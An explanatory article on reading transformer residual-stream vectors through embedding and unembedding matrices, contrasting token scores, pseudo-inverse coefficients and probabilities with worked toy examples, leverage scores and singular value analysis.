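# Reading a transformer's residual stream as tokens: pseudo-inverses and the limits of embedding-space interpretation

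## How tokens enter and leave the residual stream

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current large language models. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. Between input and output, the network represents each position in the text as a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Each layer changes this vector in turn, and a final operation converts it into the probabilities for the next token.

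Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the parts of a trained network compute, want to know what a vector in the residual stream contains. Its numbers have no labels, but the model has a matrix that turns tokens into vectors and a matrix that turns vectors into scores for tokens. Several methods use one of these matrices to translate a vector from the middle of the network into a list of words that a person can read. How these lists can be interpreted depends on how the two matrices work.

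### From a token to a vector

GPT-2 XL, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), is a convenient example because its parts are simple and many interpretability researchers have studied it. It has a vocabulary of V = 50,257 tokens and uses vectors of d = 1,600 numbers (nostalgebraist, *interpreting GPT*, 2020). The input embedding, W_E, is a table with V rows and d columns. For each token in the text, the model looks up the token's row and adds a second vector that encodes the position. The sum is the starting value of the vector h.

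GPT-2 XL then passes h through 48 layers, each with two blocks. The attention block is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads, and each head takes a weighted average of the vectors at the current and earlier positions and multiplies the result by learned matrices. The other block is a small feed-forward network, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. In both cases the model adds the block's output to h. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the two steps of a layer in essentially this form:

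h′ = h + attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, h is the sum of the starting vector and everything the blocks have added so far, which is 96 additions after the last layer of GPT-2 XL. A block can erase an earlier contribution only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

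The same additive structure explains why researchers don't interpret h one entry at a time. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole vector space, and rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The 700th entry of h therefore has no meaning of its own, though directions in the space have meaning relative to the model's matrices. The rows of the embedding tables are the directions that already have human-readable names, because each row corresponds to a token.

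Some recent models depart from the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a residual stream widened into several coupled streams. Each block takes a mix of these streams and distributes its output across them, according to *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026). Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, uses another scheme, attention residuals. *Depth Memory* (2026) explains that, in the scheme's full form, each layer receives a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier layer outputs, and the model computes new weights for each layer. In such models "the vector at layer 20" is ambiguous, so a reader must first choose which stream or mixture to interpret.

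### From the vector to a prediction

After the last layer the model rescales h. Most current models use RMSNorm, for which Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, give the formula

norm(h) = w ⊙ h / √(‖h‖²/d + ε)

‖h‖² is the sum of the squared entries of h, ε is a tiny constant (10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵) that prevents division by zero, w is a list of d learned weights, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. GPT-2 uses the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries first and adds a learned constant at the end. Under RMSNorm, doubling h leaves the result almost unchanged, so the prediction depends on the direction of h and very little on its length. The weights w stretch some entries more than others, so leaving them out of a reading can change the ranking of tokens.

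The unembedding, W_U, then converts the normalised vector into V scores, the logits. Many papers store W_U with one column per token, but giving it one row per token, like W_E, makes the two easier to compare. A token's logit is the inner product of its row with the normalised vector, which is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. For example, the inner product of (2, 1) and (1, 1) is 2·1 + 1·1 = 3. The inner product is large when two vectors are long and point in similar directions, and zero when they are orthogonal (at right angles).

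Finally the softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Only differences between logits affect the softmax output. If every logit rises by 5, every exponential grows by the same factor, which the division cancels. A logit of 12 is therefore high or low only relative to the other logits. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) point out in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* that subtracting the same vector from every row of W_U shifts all logits equally and leaves the predictions unchanged, so the predictions do not determine the component that all the rows share. This argument needs a correction for a few models, such as Gemma 4, that apply a further nonlinear function to the logits.

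The map from the final residual stream to the logits is linear apart from the normalisation. Ferrando and colleagues use this to split a logit into contributions from the original embedding, each attention head and each MLP. The split is exact if one treats the normalisation's scaling factor as a constant. Probabilities do not split this way, because the softmax makes each one depend on all the logits.

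### Scores, coefficients and why they differ

Let E be either W_E or W_U, with one row per token. There are two natural ways to relate a vector h to the rows of E. One is to compute token scores s = Eh, the inner products of h with each row. If E is W_U and h is normalised, these scores are the logits. The other is to look for token coefficients c that rebuild h as a linear combination of the rows, so that Eᵀc = h.

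The token with the highest score can have a coefficient of zero when h is written as a sum of token vectors. In a toy vocabulary with d = 2 and V = 3, let the rows be "cat" = (1, 0), "dog" = (0, 1) and "pets" = (1, 1), and let h = (2, 1). The scores are 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 3 for "pets", and the softmax gives "pets" a probability of about 67%. But h also equals two times "cat" plus one times "dog", with a coefficient of zero for "pets".

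One "cat" plus one "pets" also gives (2, 1), so the description is not unique. Because "pets" is the sum of the other two rows, adding any multiple of "cat + dog − pets" to a recipe leaves the result unchanged. The rank of a matrix is the size of its largest set of rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others. Here it is 2. The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors that the matrix maps to zero. For Eᵀ in the toy case, it consists of all multiples of (1, 1, −1), and any two recipes for the same h differ by one of these multiples.

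No vocabulary of realistic size escapes this. Vectors of d numbers have room for at most d independent directions, so the rank of E cannot exceed d, however many tokens there are. In GPT-2 XL at most 1,600 of the 50,257 rows can be independent, and the null space of Eᵀ has at least 48,657 dimensions. Newer models are no different in kind. The output matrix of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from 2026, has 248,320 rows of 2,560 numbers by Kadav and colleagues' count, or 97 tokens for every dimension. The much larger Kimi K3 has vectors of 7,168 numbers according to its model card, *Kimi K3*, and 163,840 vocabulary entries according to SemiAnalysis, about 23 per dimension. (Such counts can include a few unused rows. Liu and colleagues mention the practice of padding a vocabulary of 50,257 to 50,304.)

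If the rows of E span the whole space, every h can be written exactly as a weighted sum of token embeddings in infinitely many ways, so reporting one of them requires a rule for choosing it. The pseudo-inverse is one such rule, and it gives the weights with the smallest sum of squares. The scores are uniquely determined by h and E, but using them as the weights does not generally give back h.

### One matrix or two

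GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output, which is called weight tying (W_U = W_E). It looks up a row of the table for each token on the way in and takes inner products with the same rows on the way out. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish et al., 2026) traces the practice to two 2017 papers on recurrent networks, an earlier type of language model, where tying improved predictions and saved parameters. Tying saves a larger share of parameters in small models, since the two tables make up over 73% of all parameters in Pythia 70M but about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version.

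Smaller models now tend to tie the embedding and unembedding matrices, while larger ones tend to keep them separate. Qwen3 models tie them up to 4 billion parameters and separate them from 8 billion. Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 also keep them separate. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the models that tie them. Of the 291 open-weight repositories in Liu and colleagues' survey, 101 tie the matrices and 190 do not.

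In an untied model, a token such as "cat" has one row in W_E and another in W_U. *Representational Capacity* (2026) found these two rows to be largely orthogonal in several untied models. In an untied version of OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.012 between a token's two rows (their inner product after scaling both to length 1, so that 1 means the same direction). Even after they fitted the best linear map from one table to the other, the average rose only to 0.574. Reading h with W_E and reading it with W_U are therefore separate measurements, and a result is hard to interpret without knowing which matrix produced it.

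Tying removes the choice between input and output tables, but the shared table behaves more like an output table. Lopardo and colleagues compared the table of a tied OLMo-1B with the two tables of the untied version, again after fitting a linear map, and it matched the output table better (0.719) than the input table (0.525). The two versions had somewhat different training data, which could account for part of the gap, but a comparison of GPT-Neo with Pythia showed the same pattern. Lopardo and colleagues suggest that the table is shaped mainly by updates from its output role, which are much larger early in training than those from its input role.

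The unembedding does not undo the embedding, despite its name. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. It can only look up the current token's row and score it against W_U, so at best it reproduces how often each token follows another, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". A tied model without layers could not reproduce even these frequencies. Ignoring normalisation, it would give "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama", because both scores are the inner product of the same two rows, whereas the true frequencies depend on word order. The layers have to make up for these limits, and over the depth of the network they turn a vector that represents the current token into one that points towards the next.

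### Three questions for a token reading

A list of tokens computed from a middle layer could therefore be the answer to several different questions, and the literature does not always distinguish between them.

One question is which token the model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer or, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* puts it, if all later blocks contributed no further update. The logit lens answers this directly by applying the final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream at that layer.

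Another question is which token rows add up to h. Before the first layer, h is the current token's row, plus a position vector in GPT-2. Later, h also contains the outputs of attention heads and MLPs, which need not be sums of a few token rows. If the rows span the space, exact coefficients still exist, but they would also exist for a vector of random noise. A successful decomposition is therefore no evidence that the model built h from those tokens.

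The last question is which concepts the rest of the computation depends on. An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows how much the answers to these questions can differ. The experimenters told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", and examined the vectors at the token "ook" inside "crookedly". The input at that position was "ook" and the next token was "edly", but across a range of intermediate layers the top reading was "orange", which appeared in neither the sentence nor the instruction. The reading came from the Jacobian lens, which ranks tokens by how strongly a vector tends, on average over many texts, to raise their chances in the present or later output. Without an instruction to think of something, such target words almost never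 appeared in trials of this kind, so the sentence alone does not explain the result.

The answers can also differ for a single vector at a single layer. In the toy vocabulary, h = (2, 1) predicts "pets" and equals two "cat" plus one "dog". Suppose the next layer multiplies h by a matrix that discards the second number. Then "dog" has no effect on what that layer computes, although its score and its coefficient are both 1. Neither s nor c can show this, because both depend only on h and E.

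## Writing a vector as token scores, coefficients or probabilities

The toy vocabulary's matrix E has the rows "cat" = (1, 0), "dog" = (0, 1) and "pets" = (1, 1). Let h now be (1, 0), the embedding of "cat". Scores, coefficients and probabilities give three different lists for h, even though the single token "cat" describes it exactly.

### Scores and coefficients of the same vector

Computing the scores takes one multiplication, which gives the inner products of h with the three rows, s = (1, 0, 1), so "cat" and "pets" tie. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about (0.42, 0.16, 0.42). If h were the final normalised vector and E the unembedding, the model would give "cat" and "pets" equal chances of coming next.

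Coefficients require solving Eᵀc = h, which here amounts to two equations:

c₁ + c₃ = 1

c₂ + c₃ = 0

Two equations in three unknowns leave one unknown free. If we call it t, every exact solution has the form (1 + t, t, −t). Setting t = 0 gives (1, 0, 0), which is just "cat". Setting t = −1 gives (0, −1, 1), which is "pets" minus "dog" and also exactly equals the vector (1, 0).

The same count works for any vocabulary. If E has rank d, then Eᵀc = h is a set of d independent equations in V unknowns, so its solutions form a flat surface of dimension V − d inside the V-dimensional space of coefficient lists. For the toy vocabulary, the solutions form a straight line in three dimensions.

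The same problem arises in signal processing. In *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001) studied how to write a signal as a sum of waveforms from a "dictionary" with more waveforms than the signal has samples. They call taking the inner product of the signal with every waveform "analysis", and building a signal from weighted waveforms "synthesis". They warn against assuming that the numbers from an analysis can serve as weights in a synthesis. In the toy vocabulary, using the scores (1, 0, 1) as weights gives "cat" plus "pets", which is (2, 1) rather than the original (1, 0).

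There is still an exact relation between the two. Substituting h = Eᵀc into s = Eh gives

s = EEᵀc

where the entry of EEᵀ in row i and column j is the inner product of token i's row with token j's row. A token's score is therefore its own coefficient times the squared length of its row, plus a contribution from every other token whose row overlaps with it. With the recipe (1, 0, 0), "pets" has a coefficient of 0 and still scores 1, entirely because of its overlap with "cat". The relation holds for every exact recipe, so all of them lead to the same scores, and the scores cannot favour one recipe over another.

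Scores and coefficients also combine in the inner products that a transformer computes internally. A neuron in an MLP, for instance, responds to the inner product of the residual stream with a vector of learned weights k. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, rewrite such products as sums over the vocabulary. If c is an exact recipe for k, then

k · h = (Eᵀc) · h = c · (Eh)

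so the neuron's input is a sum, over all tokens, of the token's coefficient in k times its score in h. Take k = (2, 1) and h = (1, 0), whose inner product is 2. The recipe (2, 1, 0) for k gives 2·1 + 1·0 + 0·1 = 2, and the recipe (1, 0, 1) gives 1·1 + 0·0 + 1·1 = 2. The total is the same, but the breakdown into tokens is not: "pets" contributes nothing in one case and half of the total in the other. The rewriting is exact when E has rank d and one leaves out normalisation and biases, as Dar and colleagues do.

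### How the pseudo-inverse picks one recipe

For the toy vector, the sum of squares that the pseudo-inverse minimises is

(1 + t)² + t² + t² = 1 + 2t + 3t²

which is smallest at t = −1/3. The resulting coefficients are (2/3, −1/3, 1/3), and their squares add up to 2/3, compared with 1 for the recipe (1, 0, 0).

To get the general formula, look for a recipe of the form c = Eg, where g is some vector of d numbers. It has to satisfy Eᵀc = EᵀEg = h. The matrix EᵀE has d rows and d columns, and it has an inverse exactly when E has rank d. So g = (EᵀE)⁻¹h, and

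c = E(EᵀE)⁻¹h

Any other exact recipe is c + z for some nonzero z in the null space of Eᵀ. Since c · z = g · (Eᵀz) = 0, c and z are orthogonal, so ‖c + z‖² = ‖c‖² + ‖z‖², which is larger than ‖c‖². *Uniform Sampling for Matrix Approximation* (Cohen, Lee and colleagues, 2014) proves the formula for token-like rows with much the same argument.

*From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals and Images* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) treats the sum of squares as one of many measures of size. Minimising any other strictly convex measure would also give a unique set of coefficients, usually a different one. Minimising the sum of squares is convenient because it gives the coefficients by a simple formula that is linear in h. But nothing in a transformer's computation favours this choice, so the coefficients depend on a convention as well as on the vector.

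In the toy example,

EᵀE = [2 1; 1 2] and (EᵀE)⁻¹ = ⅓ [2 −1; −1 2]

Adjusting the vector to compensate for the overlaps between token rows gives g = (2/3, −1/3). The inner products of g with the three token rows are 2/3, −1/3 and 1/3, the same as the pseudo-inverse coefficients found earlier. Pseudo-inverse coefficients are thus the token scores of an adjusted vector.

The coefficient of −1/3 for "dog" is a side effect of minimizing the sum of squares. Spreading the weight over several tokens lowers that sum, so "pets" gets a coefficient of 1/3. This brings in an unwanted second entry, which the negative coefficient for "dog" cancels. "Dog" itself is orthogonal to h and has a score of 0, and its negative coefficient is not evidence that the model represents "not a dog".

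Strictly speaking, E(EᵀE)⁻¹ is the pseudo-inverse of Eᵀ. The pseudo-inverse of E is its transpose, E⁺ = (EᵀE)⁻¹Eᵀ, which maps V scores back to a vector of d numbers. For example, it maps the scores (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0). Software often stores h as a row, and multiplying that row on the right by E⁺ gives the coefficients. Code may therefore use the same name for the matrix that recovers a vector from scores and the one that computes coefficients from a vector.

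*Rethinking Weight Tying* (2026) uses the pseudo-inverse of the unembedding to assign each output token a position in the space of hidden states. In the notation used here, these positions are the columns of E⁺. A token with row eᵢ goes to (EᵀE)⁻¹eᵢ, so "cat" moves from (1, 0) to (2/3, −1/3). The inner product of h with this position is the token's coefficient. The paper describes its output-side view as essentially the readout of the logit lens, but the logit lens takes inner products with the original rows and therefore gives scores. The two lists are certain to agree, up to a constant factor, if EᵀE is a multiple of the identity matrix. In general they can rank tokens differently. For example, "cat" and "pets" have the same score but different coefficients.

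A person reading the vector would probably prefer (1, 0, 0), the sparsest recipe. Bruckstein and colleagues show that an exact recipe is sparser than all others if it uses fewer than half as many tokens as there are rows in the smallest linearly dependent set of token rows. In the toy vocabulary that set has three rows, so the guarantee covers only one-token recipes. The vector (2, 1), for example, has three recipes with two tokens each: two "cat" plus one "dog", one "cat" plus one "pets", and two "pets" minus one "dog".

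The count is at most d + 1, so in GPT-2 XL the guarantee covers recipes of at most 800 tokens, and it may cover far fewer. A single pair of tokens with parallel rows lowers the count to 2, and the theorem then guarantees nothing, even for a recipe with one token. Finding the sparsest recipe is also NP-hard in general, so practical methods for sparse decomposition rely on approximations or on special properties of the matrix.

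### Why coefficients are not probabilities

Coefficients can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they are not probabilities. They are easy to mistake for probabilities, especially if a program prints only the top two entries, such as "cat 0.67, pets 0.33". The full list here also includes −0.33 for "dog", and its sum is 2/3. Doubling h doubles every coefficient, whereas probabilities sum to 1 for any h.

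Applying the softmax to the coefficients would make them positive and make them sum to 1, but the result would depend on which set of coefficients one started from. The table shows three sets that each reproduce h = (1, 0) exactly, with tokens in the order "cat", "dog", "pets".

| Recipe | Sum | Sum of squares | Softmax of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0.58, 0.21, 0.21) |
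| (2/3, −1/3, 1/3) | 2/3 | 2/3 | (0.48, 0.18, 0.34) |
| (0, −1, 1) | 0 | 2 | (0.24, 0.09, 0.67) |

"Cat" ranks first in two rows and "pets" in the third, although all three sets of coefficients describe the same vector. The softmax of the scores is (0.42, 0.16, 0.42) in every case. Taking the softmax of the scores is justified when s holds the final logits, because the model is trained to make that softmax predict the next token well. The model never computes the coefficients, and it isn't trained to make their softmax match anything.

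The probabilities don't work as coefficients either. Weighting the three rows by 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42 gives about (0.84, 0.58), not (1, 0).

Some vectors are exact mixtures of tokens, meaning that they equal a weighted sum of token rows with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of the token rows. For the toy vocabulary, it is the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The vector (0.9, 0.9) lies inside this triangle, and its mixture is 10% "cat", 10% "dog" and 80% "pets". The pseudo-inverse instead gives the coefficients (0.3, 0.3, 0.6), which also rebuild the vector and have a smaller sum of squares, but add up to 1.2 rather than 1.

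The vector (2, 0) lies outside the triangle. Its exact recipes are (2 + t, t, −t), and the last two entries are both non-negative only when t = 0. The only non-negative recipe is therefore (2, 0, 0), and no mixture exists because its entries sum to 2, not 1. Yet (1, 0) and (2, 0) lead to practically the same prediction under RMSNorm, so whether h lies in the convex hull depends partly on its length, which hardly affects the output.

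Even inside the hull, the weights are usually not unique. Requiring them to sum to 1 adds only one equation, so if every token has positive weight, the weights can still vary in V − d − 1 dimensions without changing the vector. The toy triangle is an exception because it has only three corners in two dimensions. With 50,257 tokens in 1,600 dimensions, "this vector is 30% cat" would normally describe one of many possible mixtures.

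### What happens to a token's own embedding

In the toy example, the pseudo-inverse maps the embedding of "cat" to a coefficient of 2/3 on "cat" and distributes the rest among other tokens. With a realistic vocabulary, a token's own coefficient is far smaller.

Let eᵢ be the row of token i. When h = eᵢ, the token's own coefficient is

τᵢ = eᵢᵀ(EᵀE)⁻¹eᵢ

Statisticians call this number the leverage score of the row. Cohen and colleagues show that it cannot exceed 1 and that the scores of all rows add up to the rank of the matrix. The sum equals the rank because the τᵢ are the diagonal entries of E(EᵀE)⁻¹Eᵀ, a projection matrix, whose diagonal adds up to its rank. If E has rank d, the average own coefficient is therefore d/V, regardless of the values learned in training.

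In the toy vocabulary, d/V is 2/3, and all three tokens have this value. In GPT-2 XL, d/V is 1,600/50,257, or about 0.03. Assuming full rank, it is about 0.01 for Qwen3.5-4B and about 0.04 for Kimi K3. A token gets a coefficient of 1 only if its row is not a linear combination of the other rows. Since the total is d, at most d tokens can have a coefficient of 1.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that τᵢ equals the sum of the squares of all the coefficients in the recipe for eᵢ. The token's own coefficient contributes τᵢ², so the other tokens contribute τᵢ(1 − τᵢ). For an average GPT-2 XL token, 97% of the sum of squares comes from the other tokens. The right token can still stand out clearly, because this weight is spread over so many others that each has a typical size (root mean square) of only about 0.0008.

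The minimum-norm rule should produce low coefficients like these when many rows are similar. If two tokens had identical rows, giving each a weight of ½ would rebuild the shared row with a sum of squared weights of ½, while giving all the weight to one would make that sum 1. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in signal processing when they decomposed a signal that consisted of one waveform from their dictionary. The minimum-norm solution used many waveforms and made the signal look much more complicated than it was.

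Measurements on GPT-2 agree with the formula. In *Language Modeling and Discrete Encodings*, Benjamin Badger multiplied GPT-2's trained token embeddings by the pseudo-inverse of the embedding matrix. The right token's coefficient was on the order of 0.01, and the others were typically 0.001 or less. The formula predicts an average of 0.015 for the right token and a typical size of about 0.0005 for the rest in the base version of GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 numbers. Applying softmax to these coefficients would be pointless, because a coefficient of 0.015 among 50,257 values near zero becomes a probability of about 0.002%, almost the same as the uniform value.

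In *Sentence Representation with Language Models*, Badger nevertheless recovers input tokens from these coefficients. He subtracts GPT-2's position vector from the starting value of the residual stream, multiplies the result by the pseudo-inverse and takes the token with the largest coefficient. This returns the original tokens of an example sentence. The method works as long as the correct token has the largest coefficient, whatever its size.

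That condition can fail. If we add a fourth token, "cats" = (2, 0), to the toy vocabulary and decompose the embedding of "cat" again, the coefficients are 2/11 for "cat", −1/11 for "dog", 1/11 for "pets" and 4/11 for "cats", so the largest belongs to the wrong token. In general, if one row is k times another, with k greater than 1, its coefficient is k times as large, so the shorter row never has the largest coefficient for its own embedding. Tokens with identical rows always tie. The problem can also arise when rows are not parallel, but the coefficient of token j in the decomposition of token i's embedding is at most √(τᵢτⱼ), so only a token with a higher leverage score can have a larger coefficient than the right one. Recovery would be guaranteed if all tokens had the same leverage score and no two had the same row.

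Vectors that are not exact embeddings are harder to read as tokens. In another experiment, Badger tried to reconstruct a sentence from the output of GPT-2's first transformer layer. Badger started from random vectors, adjusted them until the layer's output was close to its output for the real sentence, and then picked the token with the largest coefficient at each position. With an untrained layer, this could recover "The sky is blue." With a trained layer, it produced strings such as "PsyNetMessage" and "srfAttach". Restricting the choice to words of the target sentence restored the right answer, but the slightly larger vocabulary of "The sky is blue or red depending on the time of day." gave "day or day blue or". Badger suspects that noise in the reconstructed vectors makes the largest coefficient unpredictable. The experiment cannot settle this, because the search may also have ended at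 vectors far from the original embeddings, in which case no way of reading them would have recovered the sentence.

When the vector is close to a real embedding, the tokens with the next-largest coefficients after the top one can also be informative. For a small invertible network placed after GPT-2's trained embedding, the five largest coefficients at the position of "prompt" included those for "prompts", "prompted" and "speedy".

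### From output probabilities back to the last hidden state

At the end of the network it is possible to go the other way and compute the vector from the probabilities. The softmax divides every exponential by the same total, and this total disappears when one takes the ratio of two probabilities:

ln pᵢ − ln pⱼ = sᵢ − sⱼ = (eᵢ − eⱼ) · h

In the toy vocabulary, "cat" and "pets" have equal probabilities, so their log probabilities differ by 0. Their rows differ by (0, −1), so −h₂ = 0. For "dog" and "pets", the log probabilities differ by −1 and the rows by (−1, 0), so −h₁ = −1. The two equations give h = (1, 0), the vector that produced the probabilities.

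Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) state the general result as Theorem 1 of *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. The theorem takes the log probabilities of d tokens and subtracts the log probability of one other token, the reference, from each. These d differences are a linear function of the last hidden state h, equal to Ah, where each row of A is a token's row of W_U minus the reference token's row. If A has an inverse, the d + 1 probabilities contain all the information in h. Anyone who knows W_U can then calculate h, which is otherwise known only up to multiplication by an unknown d × d matrix.

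The result holds only if the probabilities come from a softmax applied directly to W_U h, which excludes models such as Gemma 4. They must also be accurate and available for enough tokens. Finally, the differences between rows of W_U must have rank d, which is slightly stronger than requiring W_U itself to have rank d. If the third toy token were (0.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 1), the matrix would still have rank 2, but adding (1, 1) to h would raise all three logits by 1. The probabilities would not change, so they could not be used to tell the two vectors apart.

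Nazir and colleagues ran into a milder form of this problem. Their method worked better with d + 100 randomly chosen tokens than with the first d tokens of the vocabulary, probably because some of the first tokens have almost linearly dependent rows. They used the method to recover hidden prompts by training a second model to reconstruct a prompt from the target model's output probabilities. Using the compressed vector from a single generation step of Llama 2 Chat, the second model reconstructed 24.3% of prompts exactly, compared with 17.0% for an earlier method that used the whole probability distribution. For the base version of Llama 2, the figures were 27.0% and 26.6%. The compression apparently kept everything the second model needed.

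Given all V probabilities, one can use the pseudo-inverse instead of choosing d tokens. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, undo the softmax by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the mean of the logarithms. This gives the logits shifted to have mean zero, here (1/3, −2/3, 1/3). Subtracting the mean row of W_U from every row shifts the scores it produces in the same way, and the pseudo-inverse of this centred matrix maps the shifted logits back to h.

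A model's logits have only d degrees of freedom, so they obey V − d linear constraints. In the toy vocabulary, for example, the score of "pets" is always the sum of the other two scores. Finlayson and colleagues also used this fact to study a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They collected its outputs for many prompts and, from where the singular values of those outputs dropped sharply, estimated that the model used vectors of about 4,096 numbers.

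These methods recover the vector that W_U multiplies, after the final normalisation. The length of the residual stream before that step is essentially lost. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, use this to test which model produced an output. They map the log-probabilities back with the pseudo-inverse and undo the normalisation's learned weights and constants. If the model being tested produced the output, the result should have the fixed length that normalisation imposes. Among Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-oss, the model that generated an output always came closest to this length, by several orders of magnitude.

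A complete list of final probabilities is therefore as informative as the normalised vector, but the short lists that people usually read contain less information. In GPT-2 XL, the ten most likely tokens and their probabilities give nine linear equations for 1,600 unknowns. The only other information in such a list is the total probability of the remaining tokens and the fact that none of them has a higher logit than the tenth.

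## Checking whether the embedding matrix can be inverted

Whether a token matrix E "can be inverted" depends on the direction of the mapping. A complete list of logits determines the normalised vector that produced it, but different lists of token weights can produce the same vector.

### One-sided inverses

Only a square matrix can have a full inverse, and E has V rows but only d columns. If its rank is d, it has a left inverse, the pseudo-inverse E⁺, for which

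E⁺E = I

where I is the d × d identity matrix. Turning any vector h into scores and then applying E⁺ therefore gives back h exactly.

In the opposite order, the product EE⁺ is a V × V matrix of rank d, so it cannot be the identity, whose rank is V. If h = Eᵀc for some list of token weights c, the pseudo-inverse coefficients of h are EE⁺c. These equal c only if c lies in a particular d-dimensional subspace of the V-dimensional space of lists. In the toy vocabulary, the weights (1, 0, 0) produce the embedding of "cat", but the pseudo-inverse gives (2/3, −1/3, 1/3) for that embedding. In GPT-2 XL, the lists that can be recovered exactly form a subspace of at most 1,600 dimensions, out of 50,257.

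Scoring the vector against each token's embedding has the same problem, because the matrix EEᵀ, which turns token weights into scores, also has rank at most d. *interpreting GPT* gives this as the reason that scoring a token's own embedding in GPT-2 puts nearly all, but not all, of the probability on that token.

(Terminology varies here. Dar and colleagues speak of a right inverse because they write the table with one column per token. Their condition is the same: V must be at least d, and the matrix must have full rank.)

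A trained embedding matrix almost always has rank d, because a learned column is rarely an exact linear combination of the others. The singular value decomposition is more useful than the rank alone because it measures how close the columns are to being linearly dependent.

### Scores multiply by σ, coefficients divide by it

The singular value decomposition writes E as a sum of d simple pieces:

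E = Σᵢ σᵢ aᵢ vᵢᵀ

The vᵢ are orthogonal unit vectors in the residual stream. Each is paired with a vector aᵢ that has one entry for each of the V tokens, and the aᵢ are also orthogonal unit vectors. E stretches vᵢ by a factor of σᵢ, its singular value, so moving h one unit along vᵢ changes the scores by σᵢaᵢ.

Let xᵢ = vᵢ · h be the component of h along vᵢ. Then the scores and the pseudo-inverse coefficients are

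s = Σᵢ σᵢ xᵢ aᵢ

c = Σᵢ (1/σᵢ) xᵢ aᵢ

Both lists are mixtures of the same d token patterns, but the scores multiply each component by σᵢ, while the coefficients divide it by σᵢ. The lists are proportional for every h only if all the singular values are equal.

The toy matrix has singular values √3 and 1, and its token patterns are proportional to (1, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 0). For the embedding of "cat", the formulas give

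s = ½(1, 1, 2) + ½(1, −1, 0) = (1, 0, 1)

c = ⅙(1, 1, 2) + ½(1, −1, 0) = (2/3, −1/3, 1/3)

The pattern (1, 1, 2), in which "pets" has the largest entry, carries three times as much weight in the scores as in the coefficients. "Pets" therefore ties with "cat" in the scores but has only half the coefficient of "cat".

### When a singular value is small

The difference becomes extreme when two tokens have nearly parallel rows. Let "big" = (7.07, 0.07) and "large" = (7.07, −0.07), rounded to two decimals. This matrix has singular values of 10 along the first coordinate axis and 0.1 along the second. The vector h = (1, 1) has scores of (7.14, 7.00), so the two tokens look almost equally relevant, but its coefficients are (7.14, −7.00). The second entries of the rows are so small that they can add up to 1 only if a large amount of "big" is combined with a large negative amount of "large". Because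 the matrix is square and invertible, no other coefficients reproduce h exactly, so the negative weight does not come from the minimum-norm rule.

Such coefficients are also sensitive to small changes in h. If the second entry of h rises from 1 to 1.01, each score changes by 0.0007 and each coefficient by 0.07. The condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, limits how much the inversion can magnify a relative error in h, and here it is 100. The condition number of EᵀE is the square of that, 10,000, so computing the coefficients by inverting EᵀE takes more digits of precision than using the singular value decomposition.

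There are two common remedies. A truncated pseudo-inverse ignores every direction whose singular value is below a chosen cutoff. Ridge regularisation keeps all directions but replaces the factor 1/σ with σ/(σ² + λ), where λ is a positive number chosen by the user. Its coefficients are

c = E(EᵀE + λI)⁻¹h

and they minimise ‖h − Eᵀc‖² + λ‖c‖², the error in the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on large coefficients. For h = (1, 1) the methods compare as follows.

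| Method | Factor at σ = 10 | Factor at σ = 0.1 | Weights of "big" and "large" | Vector they build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 10 | 0.1 | (7.14, 7.00) | (100, 0.01) |
| Pseudo-inverse | 0.1 | 10 | (7.14, −7.00) | (1, 1) |
| Truncated pseudo-inverse | 0.1 | 0 | (0.07, 0.07) | (1, 0) |
| Ridge, λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 5 | (3.61, −3.46) | (1, 0.5) |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.099 | 0.099 | (0.14, 0) | (0.99, 0.01) |

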